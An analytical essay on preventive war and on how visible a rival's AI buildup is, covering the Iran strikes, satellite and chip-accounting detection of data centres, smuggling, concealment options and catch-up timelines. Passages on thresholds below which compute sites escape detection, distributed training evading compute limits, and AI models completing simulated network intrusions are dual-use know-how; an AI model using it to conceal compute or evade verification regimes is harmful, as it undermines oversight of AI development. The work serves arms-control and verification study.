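In 2013, Debs and Monteiro advised against attacking Iran. They thought a limited strike would have serious drawbacks, because important sites were deep underground or near cities, and would probably not end Iran's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann likewise pointed out that Iran had several important facilities, whereas Iraq and Syria had each had one.

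By mid-May 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. That was enough for about nine bombs if enriched further, which could have taken only weeks. Inspectors could measure the stock and visit the enrichment plants, but they could not easily tell whether Iranian scientists were designing a weapon. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building one, while Israel said it had evidence of secret work that could produce a bomb within months.

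Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before another round of American-Iranian talks. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The attackers could see most of the facilities clearly, but their intelligence assessments of Iran's intentions differed.

Iran had enriched uranium for almost two decades without such an attack, but by 2025 its stock had grown and it had removed some of the IAEA's monitoring equipment. An attack had also become less risky for the attacker, because Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in October 2024. Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts that each of these changes would make war more likely, but because they came together, we can't tell from this case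 which mattered most.

The strikes left Iran's programme weaker and harder to see. An early American assessment found that they had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was. On 28 February 2026, during a new round of negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Their aims now included destroying Iran's missile forces and bringing down its government, so the war was not only about a nuclear buildup. When a ceasefire began in April, inspectors had still not accounted for the uranium.

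The first attack thus delayed the programme somewhat but made it harder to see, much as the attack on Osirak may have done. In Debs and Monteiro's longer model, visibility stays the same when the rivalry resumes after a war. But if attacks lead states to hide their programmes, the next round of the rivalry is more dangerous than the last.

### What large datasets add

Cases chosen because they are famous may be unusual, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many countries and years.

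In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro count yearly shifts in power of more than 10 percent between major powers from 1816 to 2007. They find 111 on military measures but only 5 on economic and demographic measures. Powell's mechanism requires a large shift in a short time, so this suggests that the dangerous shifts usually come from arming, which a state can choose not to do, and rarely from growth. However, military figures can also jump because a war has just begun or ended, and the count does not show how many of the shifts a rival saw coming.

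*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It tests which features of the two states predicted an attack. A history of violent conflict between them has a coefficient of 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If this comes from a logit model, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, such a history multiplies the odds of an attack by about 17. Because there were so few attacks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to more than 100. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate.

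Authoritarian governments are also more likely targets. Israel never attacked Algeria's nuclear facilities, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. These findings suggest that the attacker's fear of what a rival would do with a weapon matters a good deal, as does how well the attacker can see the programme.

In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) also report that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. This fits poorly with Debs and Monteiro's view that North Korea escaped attack because it could retaliate, and with Fuhrmann's own later account of why the United States left China and North Korea alone. One possible explanation is that the data include attacks that governments seriously considered, so a government still counts as willing to strike if fear of retaliation stopped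 it only at the last moment.

A country's risk of attack increases as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons, especially if it has territorial disputes, according to a cross-national analysis described by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research project on the foreign policies of rising states. Once the country has them, the risk drops sharply, though not below that of countries that never tried. This is consistent with rivals waiting while they have time and acting when their warning time is running out.

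In all of these attacks, the attacker had at least partly discovered the programme. A programme that stayed secret until it was finished or abandoned may be missing from the data or appear with the wrong dates. The datasets therefore can't show how often secrecy succeeds, and they probably undercount the hidden buildups that matter most to the theory.

Leaders start preventive wars because of how strong they expect a rival to become, but most datasets record only how strong states were at the time. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's power and used the forecasts to estimate its future chance of winning a war. The higher a state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely its rival was to start a war against it.

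Researchers forecast these shifts from available data, so attentive governments could presumably have anticipated them too. The result is therefore evidence that states fight over power shifts they can foresee. It supports Fearon and Powell, and it contradicts Debs and Monteiro only if the rising states could have stopped their own rise.

Most arms buildups are much smaller than the shifts in these theories. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) examine ordinary military budgets in 161 countries over 75 years, using a list of 299 armed conflicts that each killed at least 25 people a year in battle. (This is João Monteiro, an economist, not the Monteiro who co-wrote *Known Unknowns*.) They look at changes within each country, to avoid comparing peaceful countries with violent ones, and control for worldwide trends and for whether the country was already in conflict.

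They find no significant link between higher spending and conflict in the same year or over the next two to three years. A 12 percent rise in spending, a typical yearly change, is associated with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26 percent of the years studied, so the reduction is about half a percentage point. The true reduction could be larger, because governments tend to spend more when they expect a war, which would hide some of the benefit.

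The effect of spending varies by regime and type of conflict. The long-run likelihood of conflict falls by 3.6 percent in democracies but rises by 0.84 percent in autocracies. In the country data, the average reduction comes from civil wars, with no discernible effect on wars between states. In Benmelech and Monteiro's analysis of pairs of countries, spending has no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. It is associated with less conflict only when they also count cases such as one country supporting the other's enemies. By that broader measure, an 11 percent rise in the pair's joint spending reduces the likelihood of conflict by 5.3 percent ten years later, but this estimate rests on only 61 conflicts.

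Open, gradual arming thus does not usually lead to war soon afterwards. That is reassuring about ordinary defence budgets, but it is little evidence about a sudden buildup that could overturn the balance of power. A country could build a decisive weapon in secret without its reported spending jumping.

### Games with real money

Researchers can randomly assign people in a laboratory to fast or slow power shifts, which they can't do with governments. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 participants from a university's subject pool.

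In each round, two players divide one dollar. Player A proposes a split, and player B accepts or rejects it. A rejection starts a "war", in which each player pays 20 cents and a lottery gives one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. B's chance of winning the lottery is 70 percent in the first round but only 30 percent from the second round on. Both players know this from the start.

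Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. Half the participants played with a 30 percent chance, so most games ended after one round and the power shift rarely mattered. According to the theory, B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents. The other half played with a 70 percent chance. B can then expect about $2.13 from fighting immediately, but at most $1.56 from accepting an offer and bargaining from a weaker position later, even if A offers the full first dollar, so B should reject every offer.

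Once participants had some experience, B rejected 51 percent of first offers in the short games and 63 percent in the long ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The evidence is stronger for offers of at least half the dollar, of which B rejected 45 percent in the short games and 61 percent in the long ones. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) used a different model and also found that people chose risky conflict more often when the future mattered more.

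But people did not follow the theory closely. In the short games, where the theory predicts peace, B rejected about half the offers, partly because A offered too little. The average offer was 63 cents, up from 56 cents when participants were new to the game. In the long games, B accepted more than a third of the offers, although fighting was worth more to B. Real bargaining seems to respond to a coming power shift, but far less sharply than the models predict with their thresholds.

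In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) studied the fear of being attacked first. Two players each received 1,500 yen and sat in front of a button for 60 seconds. A player who pressed it paid 100 yen and made the other lose 1,000 yen and the ability to strike back. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. The only financial reason to attack was to prevent the other's attack.

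Almost half of the players pressed the button, but only one in 26 did when the other player's button didn't work. Fear, rather than spite, therefore explains nearly all of the attacks. Players attacked at similar rates whether they thought the other player belonged to their own group (29 percent) or another one (32 percent). Almost everyone who attacked did so within the first second.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Players started with 1,000 yen, and an attack destroyed 500. Only 19.3 percent attacked, and again the opponent's group made no difference. Thirty percent of men attacked, compared with about 5 percent of women.

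The payoffs suggest that this fear was justified in the first version but not in the second. If each player has an even chance of being faster when both press, attacking is the better choice in the first version when the other player attacks with a probability above 18 percent. Almost half attacked, so a frightened player was right to press the button. In the second version, the threshold is 33 percent and fewer than a fifth attacked, so the players who did would have earned more on average by waiting. Players attacked less often when the first-strike advantage was smaller, as Schelling's theory predicts, although the two experiments also had different participants and time limits.

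These players risked a few dollars of an experimenter's money. They had no advisers, allies or voters, and they could not call each other or take a month to think. Governments might be more cautious because their losses would be much larger, or more aggressive because they have fought the same rival before.

The experiments also leave out secrecy. Tingley's players see the whole power shift in advance, and players in the button game get no warning of an attack. A closer test of Debs and Monteiro's model would let one player pay to arm in secret, give the other a known chance of finding out, and vary that chance.

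## How much of an AI buildup can a rival see?

In the worked example from Debs and Monteiro's model, B had to detect at least 75 percent of buildups to deter A from starting one. Nobody can give a single detection rate for AI buildups, because some parts are much easier to see than others. B can watch A build a large data centre almost from the first day. It has a rougher idea of how many chips A owns, and it may know nothing about the software A runs on them.

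### Large data centres

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a research group without access to secret intelligence finds and measures AI data centres. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and social media posts. When these sources name only a county, the researchers search satellite images of it. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked there for a large area of freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana.

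From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, except for three things around it. It has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, which appears as boxes with fans on top. It has rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's researchers use it to estimate a site's computing power in four steps:

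1. They count the cooling units and fans and measure their size. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
2. They add up the units and subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. This gives the power available to the computers.
3. They divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner bought about three months earlier.
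4. They convert the result into H100-equivalents.

If the second step gives 100 megawatts (MW), the site could hold about 82,000 H100s. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, and the equipment around it adds roughly 74 percent to that.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 MW. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. Its researchers can also misidentify equipment. They once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands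 of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Permits help fill these gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American companies usually need a permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful each one is. Permits can also show what a company plans to build before there is anything to photograph, although companies often change their plans.

Free satellite pictures are detailed enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. If B notices A's 18-month project two months after it starts, B has 16 months of warning. At that point, B would know only that A was building something large. B would be very unlikely to miss the biggest sites. Of those Epoch AI lists, an Amazon data centre in Indiana used by the AI company Anthropic draws the most electricity, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips.

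By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI had located an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it found are in the United States, where many permits are public, so its methods would probably find less in a secretive country. But a government should see more than Epoch AI does, because it has better satellites, as well as spies and intercepted messages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite pictures as an independent check on permits and company statements, and as one of several tools for monitoring a future AI agreement.

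### Where sites start to look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest unhidden site that can be found at 10,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to about 10 MW. Data centres below that size do not need unusual cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks like this | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | Mostly yes |
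| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on a 12-metre container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar units | Hardly ever from its appearance |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small stands out, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

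The direct evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. With only four small sites in the sample, even a program that could find half of all such sites would miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

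Investigators can also search electricity records, if the power company cooperates. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's use is nearly constant. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power at a nearly constant rate, and the United States has at least 137 of these mines. A 0.1 MW data centre uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those. If a search covered a million such customers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have 1,000 false leads to check.

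All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out that a state has hidden a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end of that range to be difficult to conceal. They consider the range very uncertain because researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

Whether a site of that size is worth worrying about depends on how strict a cap on AI training is. Four of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap the number of operations a developer may use to train one AI model, at levels from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day, so they would exceed the lowest cap in a day and a half but need four years to exceed the highest. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would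 exceed the highest in about five months. Satellites alone might therefore be enough to monitor a loose cap, but not a strict one.

### Counting chips

Investigators can also start from the factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Investigators who know how many chips left the factories can subtract those with known owners to find how many are unaccounted for.

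Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mix of small and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, and no hidden cluster could be larger than that. That is still a lot, since a million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2. B could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

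Chips can go missing through smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

The researchers estimated the number in two ways. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said smugglers had diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that total, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The researchers lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggled chips are discovered.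 They based that assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000.

Epoch AI then estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips in China and how much each one sells, which gave 700,000. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a similar method to estimate about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI reused parts of the CNAS model, and each estimate includes a guess about how much smuggling reporters and prosecutors missed.

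Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of these chips, so dealers advertise them and talk to journalists. A government collecting chips for a covert project would not need to do either. The smuggling figures show that very large numbers of chips can cross a border despite a ban, but they are a poor guide to how many a state could secretly gather for one programme.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *Plan A*, a plan for a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, estimates with 80 percent confidence that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, its covert project would have 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power when the deal began. The estimate assumes that China is competent at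 diverting chips and the United States at carrying out the plan's safeguards. It counts only what China could get without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents by then, the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In their 80,000 Hours summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The remaining 1 percent of that 200 million would be two million H100-equivalents, almost twice as many as Colossus 2 has today.

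Based on Epoch AI's range, the computing power smuggled into China so far amounts to between 1 and 7 percent of the world's total, and most of that range is above the covert-project estimate. The two estimates are compatible because the smuggling left plenty of evidence and took place under weaker enforcement than the plan calls for. Even so, the covert-project estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the United States enforces the rules well. The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain. The estimate also leaves out the chance that the United States discovers the project after the deal begins.

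Even without unambiguous evidence, the United States might well have hints of a project this size, such as a shipment that never arrived or a defector's story. In the versions of the hidden-arming model where intelligence can be wrong, a rival sometimes attacks on such hints.

### Under the sea and across many sites

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider it unlikely that a state could hide a data centre on the seabed, a possibility that has worried some researchers because the cold water would carry off the heat. Microsoft did keep 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent failed. But that capsule drew only 0.24 MW, and a training run on 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW.

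Repairs would be the main obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians on land can often fix a fault by replugging a cable or cleaning a connector, but nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule. A rich state could install many spares, but doing so would take a lot of money and time.

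Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more plausibly build underground or disguise the site as a factory than build underwater. They find that a rival is most likely to notice an underwater site during construction and maintenance, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines and only about 60 ships lay submarine cables. Once the site is running, heat sensors would probably miss it except in calm, shallow water, and listening devices would do only slightly better. A rival that misses the construction may therefore get no later warning.

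Spreading the work over several sites is a more serious difficulty for a rival trying to see a buildup. Developers have usually trained a large model in one place, because the chips exchange data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, discussed one such method from Google DeepMind and expected this kind of training to arrive by default and cause trouble for policies that try to control AI through computing power. A rule that applied only to single large sites would miss several small ones working together.

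But spreading a buildup across more sites gives a rival more chances to find one. If the rival had only a 10 percent chance of discovering any given site, and the chances were independent, it would have a 65 percent chance of discovering at least one of ten. That site would then give it leads to the others, since they would share suppliers, staff and network connections. Spreading the work also doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so it hides a buildup less well from chip accounting than from satellites.

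### What no satellite shows

Even if B knows exactly how many chips A has, it can't tell what A can do with them, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. If improvements in algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year, a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. In a little over two years, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could provide that capability without any change to the building.

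One reader of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that presents the plan, expects researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Limits on giant data centres would not prevent such an AI. Another reader replies that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small hidden group would be unlikely to make such a discovery. The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms as well as keep track of chips. If the first reader is right, a rival could suddenly lose its ability to see a buildup, because it would have no warning that someone had found such an algorithm.

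Finished models are also hard to judge from outside if their owner doesn't release them. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which had attracted a lot of attention among cybersecurity experts but which Chinese researchers could not try. He said China would have to steal the model to learn what it can do. He thinks the leading companies are also tempting targets because they hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws.

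A rival might not even know there was anything to steal. Suppose one of A's unreleased models found a mathematical weakness in the encryption that B's government and armed forces rely on. A could do this on chips it already runs, without a new building or an unusual purchase.

B could photograph all of A's data centres without learning of the weakness. If A then hurried to replace the encryption on its own networks, B might guess that A had found something without knowing what it was.

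A discovery like this could leave B with no warning time. B would learn of it only if A announced it, used it in a way B noticed or let it leak. Reading a rival's encrypted messages leaves few traces, so A could benefit for a long time before B found out.

B can use its own research to infer some of what it can't see. If B's models are about as good as A's, B can test its own models and assume that A's can do much the same. This works less well the further behind B is, and a government that has fallen behind is the most likely to consider a preventive attack.

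Military use is slightly easier to observe, because armed forces have to buy things. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The documents show the military buying advanced American chips, and AI models trained on American chips or on the outputs of American models. But a military can choose which contracts to publish. The documents also can't show whether a commercial data centre has started doing military work, which may require no purchase.

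### Does AI help those who search or those who hide?

AI could make buildups of all kinds easier to find or easier to conceal. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, examine both possibilities for secret nuclear weapons programmes. AI might help hide a programme by replacing some of the experts it needs and letting it get by with smaller facilities. It can also help expose one by scanning satellite pictures, trade records and shipping data. They think AI probably helps detection more than concealment today.

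In their model, one index measures how well states can hide a programme and another how well outsiders can detect it. The hiding index starts at 20 and grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because businesses keep improving the general-purpose technology behind it. The detection index starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve their methods only after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts to build a bomb over ten years. In the last two columns, more states try once hiding becomes much easier.

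| Initial doubling time of hiding technology | Usual upgrades to detection | Large, early upgrades | Usual upgrades, more states try | Large, early upgrades, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Investment in detection helps a lot when AI progress is slow or moderate. When progress is very fast, it hardly helps unless more states are tempted to seek a bomb, and even then much of the risk remains. By the model's formulas, hiders in the fastest case overtake searchers after 13 months with the usual detection upgrades and after 17 months with the large ones, so the extra investment adds only four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that when progress is this fast, governments would do better to control the technology itself or to give states fewer reasons to want a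 bomb.

The model is not meant as a forecast, and its results depend strongly on the chosen assumptions. The chance of detection falls from about 98 percent to 12 percent as hiders go from 10 points behind searchers to 10 points ahead, so the results depend almost entirely on when one side overtakes the other. The figure of 0.00 depends on when the simulation ends. After ten years of slow AI progress and large upgrades, searchers lead by only 82 to 80, and hiders would overtake them about four months later if there were no further upgrades. Without the extra states, the model can't produce more than 0.45 undetected attempts in a decade, because it assumes only one attempt every 20 years and at least a 10 percent chance of detection.

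The model's more general point, that early upgrades are worth more than late ones, probably holds for AI buildups too. Searchers have an advantage wherever the buildup needs land, electricity and cooling, because AI can't stop a 100 MW site from giving off heat. Epoch AI's researchers already use AI tools to find permits in local government databases, and programs like Clymer's could search whole countries for new sites.

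The best source on a rival's software is often a person who works on it, and AI may make such people harder to reach. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human spies will become more important because cheap AI-assisted surveillance will overwhelm analysts with noise and disinformation. But it also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a spy will meet a source.

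AI may also leave fewer people for a rival to recruit as informants. According to the forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, leaks, energy use and the need to raise money would make a secret AI project difficult but wouldn't rule one out. One of its headings is "Three can keep a secret if two are AIs". If each person on a 1,000-person project had a 0.2 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 86 percent. If AI systems took over nine tenths of the jobs, that chance would fall to 18 percent.

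## How long would a rival have to respond?

B's warning time also depends on how long A's buildup takes. For advanced AI, the buildup has four stages: A builds a data centre, trains a model in it, uses the model to speed up AI research, and turns the results into military power. The stages can overlap, and a country that already owns enough chips can go straight to training.

### From construction site to weapon

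Construction can take only months if a building and a power supply already exist. In 2024 the American company xAI got 100,000 H100 chips running in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days. A site that needs new power lines can take far longer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a government review that found American transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. It also cites a projection that a single training run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, while the largest site on Epoch AI's list draws about one gigawatt today. Projects of that size should give a rival more warning. Delays in getting power may be shorter in China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is expanding its supply much faster.

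Training takes weeks or months. Meta's failure records for Llama 3, for example, cover 54 days of a single run. If A trains on chips it already has, B may have no more than those weeks or months of warning before the model exists.

The length of the research stage is the most uncertain. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives one estimate in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* covers an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI that a leading company would fire all its human software engineers to keep, if it had to choose. The group's members give median estimates for this milestone ranging from 2027 to 2030. In the AI Futures Project's scenario presenting Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it.

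The next step is from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this step range from 9 to 18 months, depending on the forecaster. Each forecaster also gives a one-in-ten chance that it takes far longer, more than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the slowest. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress, because the forecasting model had ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems with each new algorithm. The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing, which could make progress faster.

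The time military conversion takes depends on the weapon. A model that can break into computer networks is usable as soon as its owner trusts it. New submarines often take more than a decade to design and build. Even with enormous resources, the United States took about three years to build a usable atomic bomb after starting the Manhattan Project in 1942.

### How far ahead is the United States?

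A rival that is also building AI can respond by catching up, so its options depend on how far behind it is. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight. Epoch AI's index of general capabilities shows a gap of about four months. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says this is probably too low, because a four-month gap would imply that China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the forecasters doubted.

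Models that anyone can download may be catching up with closed models in computer security. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The analysis found that downloadable models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months.

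IFP thinks the United States leads China in AI largely because it has about ten times as much AI computing power. Chinese companies make up some of the difference through distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the lead. It thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case, if the United States also tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. But a spy who copied a finished American model could erase much of that lead at once, and IFP says AI companies can't currently stop a capable state from stealing one.

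### Eight months of tests on computer networks

AISI's tests show how much can change during a lead of this length. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved.

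By 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the simulated network's design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

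The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The April and December networks also differ too much for anyone to calculate a steady rate of progress from them.

Still, about eight months passed between the two results, the same as IFP's estimate of the American lead. In December, a follower eight months behind would have had roughly the leader's April abilities, so it could sometimes take over a weak network, while the leader could reliably take over a much harder one. Defenders had the same eight months to prepare. After the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

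### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model, a cheating follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused.

The follower in this model advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. It also learns from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, δ. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower draws level after

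(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

Suppose the gap is 100 points. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But only 3.4 of those points come from its own research. The other 13.3 come from diffusion, or learning from the leader, and that gain shrinks as there is less left to learn. After six months the follower is still 31 points behind and gains only about four points a month from diffusion. It catches up after 12 months.

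This simple version holds the speed of research constant, but in Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI improves and chips accumulate. The follower still needs 12 months, and diffusion provides 81 percent of its progress at the start. If the leader could halve the rate of diffusion, say through better security, the follower would need 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would extend the time to 13.5 months.

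The leader can slow down without stopping completely. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the model, this takes about 0.9 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But at that pace the gap shrinks over time, so the leader has less and less time to react if the follower speeds up.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

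The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two, because both countries' chip stocks keep doubling every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so each year of the pause would double the starting speed of a secret programme's own research.

The catch-up time doesn't halve each year, because more chips speed up the follower's own research but not diffusion.

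In Powell's theory, war comes from a large shift in power that both sides expect. Here neither side's AI has improved, so a government that compares only the two countries' best models would not notice that its time to respond has halved.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

Gan then asks when each country would keep to the pause, which depends on how much it values survival and control of advanced AI. In the example, surviving is worth 1 to a country, and sole control is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control, worth 2. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

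| What happens | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It cheats, and the rival does not respond in time | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

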